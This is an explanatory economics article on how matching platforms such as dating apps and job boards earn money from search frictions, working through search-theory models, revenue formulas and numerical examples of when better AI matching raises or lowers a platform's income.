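# How better AI matching could undermine platform business models built on search frictions

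## Search frictions and how matching platforms are paid

Matching platforms are online services, such as dating apps, job boards and property portals, that help people find partners, jobs, workers or homes. People use them because finding a suitable match takes time, money and effort. Economists call the obstacles that make it so search frictions. Many of these platforms earn their income while people are still searching. If a dating app that charges by the month finds a subscriber a lasting partner in the first week, it loses two subscribers, because both partners cancel.

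*Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* concludes that a subscription app able to identify a user's perfect match would have a financial reason never to reveal it. The argument about motive is sound, but happy couples recommend the app to friends, subscribers who get nowhere cancel too, and users can easily switch to a rival app. Much of the revenue in hiring and housing also doesn't come from monthly fees. The conclusion may therefore hold for some platforms and not others. Each platform has to be assessed first on whether it earns more by capping match quality, which means offering worse matches than it knows how to offer, and then on how its income would change if it or a competitor adopted much better AI matching.

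### How people search

In the textbook market, everyone trades at once, at a price everyone knows. *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize for Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, describes how trade changes when buyers and sellers must spend time or money finding each other and then deal in pairs. A VoxEU column on the prize lists imperfect information about trading partners, differing wants, slow mobility and coordination failures among the sources of friction, and gives the markets for jobs, housing and spouses as examples of where they matter.

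Even a small search cost can determine whether buyers or sellers keep the gains from trade. Diamond showed this in 1971 with a model in which identical buyers learn one seller's price at a time and face a small cost to learn another. Any seller can charge slightly more than the rest without losing a buyer, because the saving elsewhere would not cover the cost of searching. Every seller can do the same, so the only stable price is the highest one buyers will pay. The model's assumptions are extreme, and later models with more realistic search produce a spread of prices instead.

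In the basic search model, options arrive one after another, examining each takes time or money, and the searcher accepts the first one above a cut-off called the reservation value. In *Long-Term Partnership Formation*, Burdett and Coles set up the problem for a Mr J who is looking for a wife, then relabel the same model as his search for a job.

A searcher meets one option a day, worth between $0 and $100 to her, with every value equally likely. She sees the value at once, and each look costs her $2. For any cut-off R, the next option beats R with probability (100 − R)/100, and when it does, it beats R by (100 − R)/2 dollars on average. One more look therefore brings an expected gain of (100 − R)²/200 dollars. That equals the $2 cost when R is 80, so she turns down a $70 option and waits for one worth at least $80. One option in five is that good, so on average she looks five times, spends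 $10 on looking, and ends up with an option worth $90.

Chade, Eeckhout and Smith (2015), in *Search and Matching Models in Microeconomics*, give the general form. With c as the cost of a look and F(w) as the share of options worth no more than w, the reservation value R solves

$$c = \int_R^{\infty} [1 - F(w)]\,dw.$$

R rises when inspecting an option takes less time or money. It also rises when options vary more around the same average, because the searcher can decline the bad ones and take a good one.

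### When both sides must agree

Unlike a shopper buying a toaster, someone looking for a partner, a job or a home can be turned down. With the same numbers as before, suppose the other person searches in the same way and has tastes unrelated to hers. An option above her reservation value R is now worth something only if the other person also says yes, which happens with probability (100 − R)/100. The expected gain from a meeting shrinks to (100 − R)³/20,000, and setting that equal to 2 gives a reservation value of about 66. She is less choosy than before, but her search takes longer because only about 12% of meetings end in a match, so she needs between eight and nine meetings on average. Chade and colleagues report the same drop in standards for a hiring committee that must be unanimous, since each member knows that a colleague may block a candidate they like.

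Most of the loss comes from wasted effort. In the example, about two-thirds of the people she likes turn her down. Kanoria and Saban model this waste in *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms*. Users in their model must spend effort to find out how much they like each candidate, and may then learn that the interest is not mutual. They also find that when looking takes little effort, people who receive proposals are more selective than is best for the market as a whole, because they ignore the harm their refusals do to proposers.

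Two-sided choice also produces sorting. When everyone agrees on who is desirable, the most desirable people refuse everyone below some level, the next group can match only with each other, and the same happens further down the ranking. This pattern is called assortative matching, which Chade and colleagues loosely describe as "the best matched with the best". Burdett and Coles show that when there are search frictions and people's payoffs depend only on their partner's desirability, people fall into classes and marry within them. Faster meetings produce more and narrower classes, until in the limit the tenth-ranked woman marries the tenth-ranked man. Faster meetings can also leave some people worse off. In their model with two types, the more desirable type may start refusing the less desirable type, whom they accepted when meetings were slower.

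Whether assortative matching also maximises total value depends on how partners' qualities combine. Suppose a match is worth the product of the partners' scores. Pairing a 3 with a 3 and a 1 with a 1 yields 9 + 1 = 10, while two mixed pairs yield 3 + 3 = 6. Economists call such qualities complements, and assortative matching then maximises the total. If the qualities are substitutes, mixed pairs give a higher total.

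*Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a dating platform where users normally bear a cost to learn whether someone likes them. Giving some users this information free made their matches less sorted, meaning that partners' attributes were less alike. This does not refute the class model, which concerns how often people meet. One plausible explanation is that users who cannot see who likes them play safe by approaching people like themselves. The effect of reducing friction on who matches with whom therefore depends on which friction is reduced.

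### Three things "better matching" can mean

Search speed is how often a user meets a possible match. If the searcher in the one-sided example sees two options a day instead of one, at the same cost per day, each look now costs 1 and her reservation value rises from 80 to about 86. Because she is choosier, her search doesn't halve but shortens from five days to about three and a half.

Fit information is what the platform knows and reveals about how well two parties suit each other. Buyukeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026) distinguish lower search costs from a smaller gap between what each side knows when they set out what economic theory would predict from dating apps. In practice the two can overlap. *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2026) contrasts Tinder, which offers only basic filters such as distance and so leaves users to swipe through many profiles, with Hinge, where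 users can filter on education, religion, height and more. A filter that removes profiles the searcher would have rejected on sight has the same effect as showing her profiles faster. If it removes every option worth less than 50 and she still sees one a day at a cost of 2, her reservation value is again about 86 and her search again takes about three and a half days.

Information about fit is distinct from faster search when it concerns something users can't see when they meet, such as whether they will still get on after a year. Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024), in *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, model couples who discover their fit only after leaving the platform together, and who may split up and pay to come back. In the model, the platform profits from faster search but loses from better fit information, because better-suited couples don't return.

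The matching rule determines who meets whom on a platform. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (2021) describes an easy case. If sports fans marry only sports fans and outdoor enthusiasts marry only outdoor enthusiasts, a platform that knows this should not introduce members of one group to the other. With two groups of equal size, random introductions waste half of all meetings, and a better rule avoids this waste without harming anyone. The problem is harder when everybody wants the same people. Every meeting takes up two users, so a rule that shows the most sought-after users to each other more often must show them to everyone else less often. A platform can speed up search for all its users at once, but it can't give them all more access to the most popular users.

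A platform's interest in how well people are matched can differ from its interest in how quickly they meet. Wittbrodt (2025), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, studies a profit-maximising platform that sells access to different pools of potential partners at different prices. Under his main assumptions, the platform gains nothing from mixing the pools and chooses perfectly assortative matching. But when it can also set how often people meet, it may slow down meetings for less sought-after users so that the others have more reason to pay for the expensive pool.

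### Ways of charging

| Way of charging | Example | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|
| By time | A monthly subscription to a dating app | Users who keep searching and keep paying |
| By attention | A free dating app that shows advertisements between profiles | Time on the screen |
| By click or lead | A housing portal that sells a buyer's enquiry to an estate agent | Enquiries, whether or not a sale follows |
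| By success | A recruiter who takes a percentage of the new employee's salary | Completed matches |
| By entry | A matchmaking agency with a joining fee | New customers, and old ones who come back |

A lead is a possible customer's contact details or enquiry. Success fees are much older than platforms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that human agents often charge a percentage of the transaction. Businesses also mix these methods. A dating app may show advertisements to free users, sell subscriptions to others, and charge separately to show users who has already liked them. In that last case, the platform is charging to remove friction that its own design creates.

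How a platform charges does not by itself determine its incentives. In the model by Antler and colleagues, newcomers join free and everyone who returns pays an entry fee. The platform collects this fee before a match happens, but it still prefers couples who come back. The three economists argue that a monthly charge would lead to the same outcome.

Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, points out that instead of charging by time, a platform could in principle set a high personal fee for each user, deliver the best match in the first period, and collect everything the match is worth. She explains why this is rare by how users behave. People dislike paying up front but will put up with advertisements, and those who overrate their own desirability expect a short search, so a monthly charge looks cheaper to them than it turns out to be.

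### Degrading, underinvesting and failing to predict

A user who gets poor suggestions can't tell why. Three quite different situations produce the same disappointing screen.

A platform may deliberately show a user a worse match than the best one it has because doing so earns it more money. Gieselmann explains how this could happen when a platform relies on advertising or cannot charge high enough fees. The platform recommends less sought-after users to more sought-after ones, expecting a refusal, so that both keep searching and bring in revenue for another period.

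The platform may instead be underinvesting. It hides nothing, but it has never paid to find out who would suit whom, because the benefit would go to users rather than to the platform. The missing information about fit in the model by Antler and colleagues is an example. They also find a milder form of underinvestment, in which the platform spends too little on search speed, even though faster search raises its profit, because it ignores what users gain. Most companies underinvest in this milder way, which can happen without any conflict between company and customer.

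Matching may also be a hard problem. Kanoria and Saban assume that a large part of attraction is personal taste that the platform "cannot easily uncover". Shahidi and colleagues argue that even when an AI system acts for a single user, people cannot fully state what they want, and the system may misread what they do state. They expect the difficulty to grow with the number of things a person cares about. A home seller mostly weighs price against speed, while a buyer weighs commute, schools, layout, safety and many other things, and small errors in reporting them add up.

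It is difficult to infer a platform's intent from its design alone. Kanoria and Saban show that concealing information can help users. In their model, some employers ignore ordinary workers while waiting for a top candidate, and many of these employers leave without hiring anyone. Hiding the quality ratings and letting only employers make first contact can raise average welfare considerably. The dating app Bumble restricted contact in a similar way when it launched with a rule that women start the conversation. Evidence that a platform degrades its matches therefore has to show that it had a better match available and passed it over for revenue, which outsiders rarely see directly.

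Better AI helps users directly where the obstacle to good matches was prediction. Where the platform was underinvesting in matching, AI makes it easier to find out who suits whom but gives the platform no more reason to improve matches. Where the platform deliberately degrades matches, better prediction may make them worse. In Gieselmann's model, more data about users lets the platform work out which mismatches will keep them searching.

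## Working out whether a better match raises or lowers revenue

What a subscription platform earns from a new user is the monthly fee times the number of months that user stays. Let p be the fee, h the share of subscribers who leave each month because they have found someone, and g the share who leave each month because they have given up. A subscriber who has the same chance of leaving at the end of every month pays for 1/(h + g) months on average, so

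$$\text{revenue per joiner} = \frac{p}{h+g}.$$

The inputs in the worked examples are illustrative. Suppose the monthly fee is $20, and each month 5% of subscribers leave because they found a match and 15% leave because they gave up. The average subscriber then stays for five months and pays $100, and a quarter of those who leave have found a match.

If better matching doubles h to 0.10 and nothing else changes, the average stay falls to four months and revenue per joiner falls to $80. Revenue drops by a fifth rather than half because most people were already leaving for other reasons. To make up the loss, the platform must raise its fee by 25%, to $25, or attract 25% more joiners at the old fee.

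Users who can see that an app works may also be slower to give up on it. If g falls from 0.15 to 0.10, the total exit rate returns to 0.20 and revenue to $100, although half of all departures now result from matches.

| Illustrative case | h | g | Average stay | Share leaving matched | Revenue at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 months | 25% | $100 |
| Match rate doubles | 0.10 | 0.15 | 4 months | 40% | $80 |
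| Match rate doubles and fewer give up | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 months | 50% | $100 |

With the fee and the number of joiners fixed, revenue rises only if g falls by more than h rises. That may be impossible when few people give up to begin with. If g had started at 0.02, revenue per joiner would have been about $286, and doubling h would have cut it to $200 even if g fell to zero. So the conflict between a subscription app and its users is greatest when the app already works well.

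### Whether fewer people would give up

*Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* argues that dating apps lose more users to impatience and a shortage of candidates than to matches. It cites Pew Research Center survey figures showing that three in ten Americans had tried dating apps and fewer than one in ten had found a serious relationship through them. A newer poll by the survey firm SSRS (2026) looks much more favourable, with half of the people who had ever used a dating site or app reporting a committed relationship with someone they met there. But that is a lifetime figure, and people often subscribe more than once. If each spell of searching ends in a match one time in four, as at the starting point above, 44% of people will have matched after two spells and 58% after three. The poll is therefore compatible with a market in which most users who leave do so without a match and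 g has plenty of room to fall.

There is some evidence that it would. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) counted how many matches users of a large Japanese dating platform received in February 2025 and checked who logged in again in March. Users with few matches were much more likely to have left, and the first few matches made the most difference. But a match here is only a mutual "like", which comes long before a relationship, so a platform could provide more matches and lower g without raising h. Keen users also collect more likes and would have logged in again anyway, so part of the pattern may not be causal.

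An experiment avoids that last problem. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports one on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job site where recruiters write to candidates. For about 3,000 recruiters, the site moved up some candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages. A similar number of recruiters saw the usual ranking. Over four weeks, the odds that a candidate went inactive were about 4% lower in the first group, which could be chance (p = 0.13). If the effect is real and applies equally to the dating example, it would lower g from 15% to about 14.4%, still above the 10% needed to break even. The change to the ranking was slight, and a large advance in prediction might have a much bigger effect, but an analyst should measure the fall in g rather than assume it.

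### Customers who return and customers they send

Many matches end, and some of the people in them come back. If a share r of matched users return later on the same terms, each match costs the platform only 1 − r of a customer, and lifetime revenue per joiner becomes

$$\frac{p}{g+(1-r)h}.$$

If half of matched users return, lifetime revenue starts at $114.29 instead of $100. Doubling h lowers it to $100, a loss of only 12.5%, because half of the extra departures are temporary. But better matches may also last longer, which is why the platform in the model by Antler and colleagues loses from better fit information. If the return rate drops to 30%, lifetime revenue falls to $90.91, and the total loss is back to about 20%.

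Half is probably too high a guess for a single app's return rate. YipitData's *Bumble Won Back 35.3% of Former Payers Who Paid for Dating Again* uses emailed receipts from American subscribers who paid for an app in the first half of 2025 and stopped in the second. Only 21% to 23% of them paid for any of the tracked dating apps in the first half of 2026. Among those who did, 57.3% of former Tinder payers went back to Tinder, compared with 35.3% for Bumble and 27.7% for Hinge. Multiplying the two percentages gives a return rate of about 12% for Tinder and 6% to 7% for the others. These rates cover everyone who stopped paying, whether or not they found a match, and half a year is too short to capture people who return after a three-year relationship ends. The rate is also higher for a company with several apps, such as Match Group, which owns both Tinder and Hinge and so keeps a customer who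 moves from one to the other.

Satisfied couples also talk. Match Group's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to American regulators, tells investors that users' success attracts new users through word of mouth. Suppose each matched user brings in w subscribers who would not otherwise have joined, and they behave like everyone else. The formula becomes

$$\frac{p}{g+(1-r-w)h}.$$

When r + w equals 1, h drops out because every matched user who leaves is replaced, so faster matching does not reduce revenue. Above 1, faster matching raises revenue even with the fee and g unchanged. Reaching 1 is hard. With a return rate of 30%, each couple would have to bring in 1.4 new paying subscribers. Timing makes it harder, since couples cancel at once and their friends sign up later, if at all. Match Group reports that some features meant to improve users' outcomes have reduced revenue and user numbers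 in the short term. It expects the strategy to pay off eventually but warns investors that it may not.

### When the fee follows the match

Suppose the platform drops the monthly charge and collects a $400 success fee from each user who leaves matched. At the starting point 25% of joiners do so, which brings in $100 per joiner, the same as the subscription. When h doubles, the share rises to 40% and revenue to $160. So the improvement that cost the subscription platform a fifth of its revenue earns this one 60% more. (Success fees have drawbacks of their own, including users who don't report a match.)

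In principle, a subscription could capture the same gain. If a match is worth $400 to a user and the chance of one is 5% a month, a month's search is worth $20. If the chance rises to 10%, it is worth $40. A platform that raised its monthly fee to $40 would collect $160 over the average four-month stay, the same as with the success fee. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* uses the same rule for when a user stops paying, except that the value of a match shrinks as the user loses patience.

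The subscription platform in the first example therefore loses money only because it doesn't raise its fee. It would break even at $25, which users would pay if they believed their monthly chance had risen from 5% to 6.25%, only a quarter of the true improvement. Wittbrodt reaches a related result in a model where users know which pool of partners they are paying to search. Under his main assumptions, even a platform that collects fees only from unmatched users gains nothing by distorting whom they meet to keep them unmatched longer.

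Real daters know much less. They can see an app's price before choosing it, but they can't inspect the quality of its matches, and they learn little from experience because luck plays such a large part. With a 5% monthly chance of a match, 74% of people who keep searching are still single after six months, compared with 53% with a 10% chance. Six months without a match is therefore ordinary on either app, and a user can hardly tell from it which one she was on. It also takes years to find out how long a relationship will last.

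Dating companies change their prices, so the fee can't be treated as a constant. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of paying users fell by 6% in a year at Match Group and by 16.4% at Bumble, and that both companies are charging more per subscriber to make up for it. Bumble would need about 20% more from each remaining subscriber to keep revenue level. Because these price rises come in a shrinking market, they are not evidence that people will pay more for better matches.

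### A job board paid by the click

Suppose a job board charges employers $1.50 for each click on a job advertisement. If it takes 100 clicks to produce one hire, the board earns $150 per hire. If better matching cuts the number of clicks to 50, revenue falls to $75 per hire, unless employers double their bids to $3.

Employers can afford to pay $3 a click, because a hire still costs them $150 and they have fewer unsuitable applications to read. If each click also takes $1 of staff time, the full cost of a hire was originally $250, and the employer could pay up to $4 a click without being worse off. The board could also make up the lost revenue if cheaper hiring led employers to fill twice as many vacancies.

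Whether bids double depends on what employers can measure and how hard they compete for the same applicants. A warehouse company that buys 10,000 clicks and gets 200 hires instead of 100 will notice, and it can compare that figure with other boards before setting its next budget. An estate agent who buys leads can do the same with completed sales. Both can then bid more for the better source, and if their rivals have made the same calculation, competition will push the price up. A café owner who hires one cook a year has no such record and is in much the same position as a dater. Even large employers need time to collect the figures, so a board that improves its matching should expect revenue to dip before bids catch up. If bids rise only halfway, to $2.25, the board earns $112.50 per hire.

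### The comparison with planned obsolescence

People suspect manufacturers of a similar practice, planned obsolescence, which means making goods with uneconomically short lives so that customers have to buy again. The standard objection is that buyers who know a washing machine will soon break pay less for it, so the manufacturer gains nothing.

Bulow, in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), showed that a monopolist may still shorten product lives. In his two-period example, a unit that lasts both periods costs no more to make than one that fails after the first. A monopolist that rents out its units makes all of them last and earns 4,050. One that has to sell them lets half wear out after the first period and earns 3,725. Once customers have bought the first batch, the seller has an incentive to produce more, which lowers the value of what they own. Buyers foresee this and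 pay less from the start. Shorter lives reduce the problem because fewer old units are left to lose value.

A dating subscription charges by the period, like the rental in Bulow's model, but it has the opposite effect because the app collects money only until its product works. The equivalent of Bulow's rental, in which the firm collects money for as long as its product works, would be a fee for each month that a couple stays together.

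His buyers, unlike daters, also know in advance how long a product will last. *Planned obsolescence* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that if sellers cannot credibly show that their goods are durable, the market may settle on cheap ones that soon fail. Dating is closer to this case. An app that invests in lasting matches but cannot prove it ends up with shorter subscriptions and cannot charge a higher fee to make up for them.

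A promise would help only if users believed it. Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev (2025), in *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence*, model a seller that can shorten a product's life after the sale, for instance through a software update. The seller does so, but would have earned more if it could have committed beforehand not to. A dating app can likewise change its matching rule after people have subscribed, and subscribers have little way of noticing.

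### Inputs to collect and common errors

| Input | Where to find it | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue per user, less the cost of serving that user | Billing and cost records | Treating the fee as fixed when matches improve |
| Share leaving matched each month (h) | Exit surveys; confirmed engagements or hires | Counting every departure as a success |
| Share giving up each month (g) | Exit surveys of the remaining leavers | Assuming that it stays the same when matches improve |
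| Return rate after a match (r) | Reopened accounts, followed for several years | Using the return rate of everyone who left |
| New customers per match (w) | Asking new users how they heard of the platform | Ignoring word of mouth, or counting people who would have joined anyway |

The split between h and g matters most and is the hardest to observe. An analyst who attributes the whole 20% monthly exit rate in the example to matches will predict that doubling the match rate halves revenue to $50, when it would actually fall to $80. Billing data alone cannot prevent this mistake. YipitData's *90% Of Lapsed Tinder Payers Leave The Category* (2026) found that 90.3% of 6,089 Americans who stopped paying for Tinder bought no competing dating app in the following year. YipitData treats this as disengagement, but someone who left after falling in love has the same billing record as someone who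 lost hope or moved to a free app.

The most direct remedy is to ask people. Dechant, Spann and Becker (2019), in *Positive Customer Churn*, combined survey answers with behavioural records for 1,369 customers to separate those who left online dating satisfied from those who left dissatisfied. Some platforms can observe success directly. According to *Nonparametric Estimation of Matching Efficiency and Elasticity in a Marriage Agency Platform* (2025), the Japanese marriage agency network IBJ records more than 10,000 confirmed engagements a year. Ordinary apps have to rely on indirect signs. *Tinder and the dating app retention paradox*, a blog post from the software company Amplitude, suggests checking whether users exchanged phone numbers before they went quiet and whether they reappeared weeks later. Exchanging numbers is an imperfect sign of success, since many people do so and never meet.

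The formula also assumes that the chance of leaving is the same every month. Curry (2025), in *Dating App Benchmarks (2025)*, reports that fewer than 5% of monthly subscribers are still active after a year. At a constant rate, at least 22% would leave each month, close to the 20% in the example. But 69% renew at the second renewal and 77% at the third, so subscribers who have stayed longer are less likely to leave. With real data, it is safer to add up the share of joiners still paying in each month and multiply the total by the monthly fee, separately for users who did and did not receive the better matches.

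## Checking whether the fee structure makes worse matches profitable

A platform that decides who meets whom can influence how soon its users leave. Gieselmann and Wittbrodt each model how a profit-seeking platform would use that influence, and their results seem to conflict. In Gieselmann's model, the platform often gains by introducing people who will turn each other down. In Wittbrodt's main case, it gains nothing by doing this, even if only unmatched users pay. Both models have a monopoly platform, users who agree on who is desirable, and partners whose qualities are complements, so assortative matching normally creates the most value. The results differ because the two models differ in how freely the platform can set its fees.

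### Search diversion

The motive is easiest to see in a market where only one side chooses. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models an intermediary, such as a shopping mall or an online marketplace, that gives consumers access to two stores. Each consumer prefers one store but doesn't know which, and bears a cost for every visit. The intermediary knows which store each consumer prefers. It diverts search when it sends some consumers first to the store they like less, much as a supermarket does by putting the milk at the back.

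Suppose a visit to the preferred store is worth 0.8 and a visit to the other store 0.2, and the cost of a visit ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across 100 consumers. If the intermediary sends everyone to their preferred store first, 80 consumers come, and the 20 with the lowest costs also visit the other store. If it diverts half of them by sending them to the other store first, only 60 come. All 60 visit their preferred store, and 40 of them also visit the other. When the intermediary earns 1 per visit to a preferred store and 2 per visit to the other, diversion raises its revenue from 120 to 140. When it earns only 0.5 per visit to the other store, diversion lowers its revenue from 90 to 80.

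In general, some diversion pays if

$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} < \frac{F(u_1)-F(u_2)}{(u_1-u_2)\,f(u_1)},$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the average revenues from a visit to the preferred and the other store, u₁ and u₂ are what those visits are worth to consumers, F(c) is the share of consumers whose cost is at most c, and f is its density. When costs are evenly spread, the right-hand side equals 1, so diversion pays whenever the store people like less brings in more.

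Hagiu and Jullien find another motive for diversion when the intermediary has to charge both stores the same fee. What the less popular store can afford limits the fee, so sending that store extra visitors lets the intermediary charge both stores more. An intermediary that can charge each store separately doesn't have this motive. Diversion can also push stores to cut their prices, which gives consumers back some of what they lose. *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) shows that a platform that charges consumers an entrance fee diverts less than one that cannot, because people will pay more to enter a place where they quickly find what they want. The paper contrasts The New York Times, which sold subscriptions and showed a moderate amount of advertising, with Forbes, which was free and showed much more.

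### When the other side can refuse

Users of a matching platform can refuse each other, which gives the platform a way to prolong search that a shopping mall lacks.

The platform in Gieselmann's model serves two sides, such as workers and firms. It knows how desirable each user is and commits to a matching rule. It can choose any rule, whereas the platform in the model by Antler and colleagues can only screen out pairs below a chosen level of fit. At the start of each round, a user drops out with probability δ, for instance because she has met someone elsewhere. If she stays, she pays a fee or puts up with advertisements, a burden of s in either case, and gets one introduction. Two people who meet each see how desirable the other is, and they leave together if both accept.

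Gieselmann studies the market in a steady state, in which as many users of each type arrive as leave. If m is the chance that an introduction ends in a match, then

$$\text{entrants per round} = \text{users on the platform} \times [\delta + (1-\delta)m].$$

A lower m means more users on the platform at any time, and all who stay active pay every round. But the platform can't push m down to zero, because users decide whom to accept and whether to stay. A user accepts a candidate if the match is worth more to her than V, the value of searching on. When dropping out is worth nothing,

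$$V = (1-\delta)\,[-s + m v + (1-m)V],$$

where v is what she gains from the match she is waiting for. V plays the same part as the reservation value in the basic search model, except that here the platform controls how often good candidates turn up.

The platform can keep pairing more sought-after users with less sought-after ones in matches that end in refusal, and charge both for another round, as long as good candidates appear often enough to keep them from settling or quitting.

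### A worked case

Suppose there are two types of user, high and low, with scores of 2 and 1. Each partner in a match gets a value equal to the product of their scores, which is 4 for two high types, 2 for a mixed pair and 1 for two low types. The dropout probability is 0.1. The platform charges everyone 0.5 a round and cannot charge more.

If it introduces equals to each other, everybody accepts at once. To find how far it can go the other way, start with a high type. She keeps refusing low types as long as waiting is worth at least the 2 she would get by accepting one. If x is the chance that her next introduction is to another high type, the limit is where

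$$2 = 0.9\,[-0.5 + 4x + 2(1-x)],$$

which gives x ≈ 0.361. A low type can only match with another low type, since high types refuse, and stays as long as searching is worth at least nothing. If y is the chance of meeting another low type, the limit is 0 = 0.9(−0.5 + y), so y = 0.5.

The platform therefore introduces high types to each other only 36% of the time and low types to each other only 50% of the time. The remaining introductions pair a high type with a low type and end in a refusal. High types now search for 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.361) ≈ 2.35 rounds on average and low types for 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.82, when one round would have been enough. Since the fee is unchanged, revenue per entrant rises by the same factors.

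Each failed introduction uses up one user of each type, so both limits can hold at once only if about 605 high types arrive for every 1,000 low types. The table gives the platform's revenue from a group of that size. It also includes Gieselmann's benchmark, a platform that knows nothing about its users' types and introduces users at random.

| What the platform does | Charge per round | Rounds, high type | Rounds, low type | Revenue |
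|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces equals at once | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 720 |
| Introduces people at random | 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 1,290 |
| Arranges refusals | 0.5 | 2.35 | 1.82 | 1,460 |
| Introduces equals at once | 4 for high types, 1 for low types | 1 | 1 | 3,080 |

Suppose a platform that had been matching at random acquires a technology that reveals everyone's type. If it can't raise its charge, using the technology to match people well cuts its revenue by 44%, from 1,290 to 720, while using it to arrange refusals raises revenue by 13%. If it can charge each type what an immediate match is worth, good matching earns more than twice as much as either random matching or arranged refusals. Better prediction is valuable to the platform in every case, as Gieselmann proves more generally, but whether users benefit depends on the fee structure.

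Users lose more from the arranged refusals than the platform gains. Compared with an immediate match at the same charge, a high type's expected gain falls from 3.15 to 2, while the platform collects only about 0.61 more from her. The difference is lost because some people drop out while they wait. The share of high types who leave without a match rises from 10% to 24%, and the share of low types from 10% to 18%.

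Every couple that forms in this example is still a pair of equals, so the platform has delayed matches without creating mismatches. Gieselmann finds that when the entrants include somewhat more high types, the platform does better if high types sometimes accept low types, which produces some mismatched couples. These occasional matches keep low types searching longer, and the larger pool of low types lets the platform prolong the high types' search as well.

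### Where the limits on fees come from

Gieselmann proves that assortative matching is the most profitable rule when the platform can charge each type the full value of an immediate match. It stops being the most profitable if a ceiling keeps the fee for any type above the lowest far enough below that value. In the worked example, a ceiling on the high types' fee does this if it is below about 1.78, or 44% of what the match is worth to them. Under such a ceiling, a high type would turn down a low type and pay again, so the platform gains by showing high types a few low candidates. It has to lower the low types' fee a little to keep them searching, but if such meetings are few, the extra payments from high types exceed that loss.

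Gieselmann cites Apple's App Store as an example of a price ceiling, since it caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99. Traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times as much. A dating company could sell a more expensive package on its own website, so the cap is probably less of an obstacle than users' reluctance to pay a large sum up front.

A single fee for everyone can have the same effect as a ceiling. To keep the low types, the platform can't charge more than they will pay, which is much less than an immediate match is worth to the high types. Gieselmann shows that with two types and one fee, a platform that serves both never chooses fully assortative matching. When there are many high types, it may prefer to drop the low types. In the worked case, a platform free to choose its single fee would earn about 2,180 by charging 4 and serving only high types. Job boards often charge one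 price per click within a submarket, and dating apps charge everyone on a tier the same price.

The gain from arranging refusals also depends on how low the price ceiling is. If the ceiling in the worked case were 1 rather than 0.5, the platform could charge everybody 1, introduce equals immediately and earn about 1,440, almost as much as it earns by arranging refusals at 0.5. A platform that can raise its price even part of the way towards the value of a match may therefore gain little from delaying matches at the old price.

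Advertising limits a platform's revenue differently, because doubling the number of advertisements a user sees in one round less than doubles the revenue. Suppose revenue equals the square root of the annoyance the advertisements cause. One round with an annoyance of 1 brings in 1, while four rounds with an annoyance of 0.25 each bring in 0.5 per round, or 2 in total. So an advertising platform would rather show a few advertisements in each of many rounds than many in one, which requires users to keep searching. If many users drop out on their own, they leave before seeing most of the advertisements, so Gieselmann's result for advertising holds only when the dropout probability is low enough.

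A platform that could charge tailored fees might still choose advertising, but only if the advertising revenue is much larger than the annoyance to users. In the worked case, if the annoyance lowers users' payoff by 0.5 a round, advertising would have to earn more than about 1.06 a round, just over twice as much, to be more profitable than the tailored fees of 4 and 1.

### Users who overrate themselves

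In Gieselmann's model, the platform has no reason to delay anyone if fees are tailored and users judge their prospects correctly. She then adds some low types who believe they are high types and never learn otherwise. They reject other low types because they expect a high type to accept them eventually. No high type does, so they search until they drop out.

To exploit overconfident users, the platform cuts the high types' fee. At a fee of 4, everyone who pays it would accept the first candidate, because another round would cost too much. In the worked case, the platform has to lower the fee to about 1.78 before an overconfident user thinks it worth waiting. She then pays for nine rounds on average, about 16 in total, although the only match open to her was worth 1. Real high types still match in their first round, so the platform earns about 2 less from each of them. The lower fee is therefore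 profitable only if there are enough overconfident users, and with these numbers it is enough for one low type in ten to be overconfident.

Gieselmann cites surveys in which unemployed people overestimate how quickly they will find work and do not lower their expectations enough over time. Her evidence on spending is weaker. She mentions reports that fewer than 10% of Tinder's users account for a disproportionate share of its revenue, with heavy spenders paying about ten times the $30 average. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but so would keenness or wealth.

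### Selling access to a pool of partners

Wittbrodt's platform can't tell which users are high types. It offers a menu of search pools, each with its own fee and mix of possible partners, and lets users choose. A high type can choose the cheap pool, so the platform has to leave her at least as well off in the expensive one. Economists call the surplus she keeps as a result her information rent.

Sellers who can't tell their customers apart often make the cheap version worse. For example, a software company may remove features from its basic edition so that businesses will buy the full one. Wittbrodt shows that mixing up whom people meet in a matching platform's cheap pool usually has the opposite effect.

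A one-round example that leaves out the waiting and bargaining in his full model shows why. Sixty low types and forty high types get one introduction each, and matches are worth 4, 2 and 1 as before. The platform can either keep the two types apart or introduce twelve low types to twelve high types.

| | Separate pools | Mixed pools |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap pool's value to a low type | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cheap pool's value to a high type | 2 | 2.4 |
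| Fee for the cheap pool | 1 | 1.2 |
| High type's rent | 1 | 1.2 |
| Expensive pool's value to a high type | 4 | 3.4 |
| Fee for the expensive pool | 3 | 2.2 |
| Total revenue | 180 | 160 |

When the pools are separate, the cheap pool contains only low types, so the platform can change that pool's mix only by adding high types. Meeting a high type instead of a low type is worth 1 more to a low type and 2 more to a high type who has chosen the cheap pool, because qualities are complements. Mixing therefore makes the cheap pool more tempting to the high types the platform wants to keep out of it, and their rent rises.

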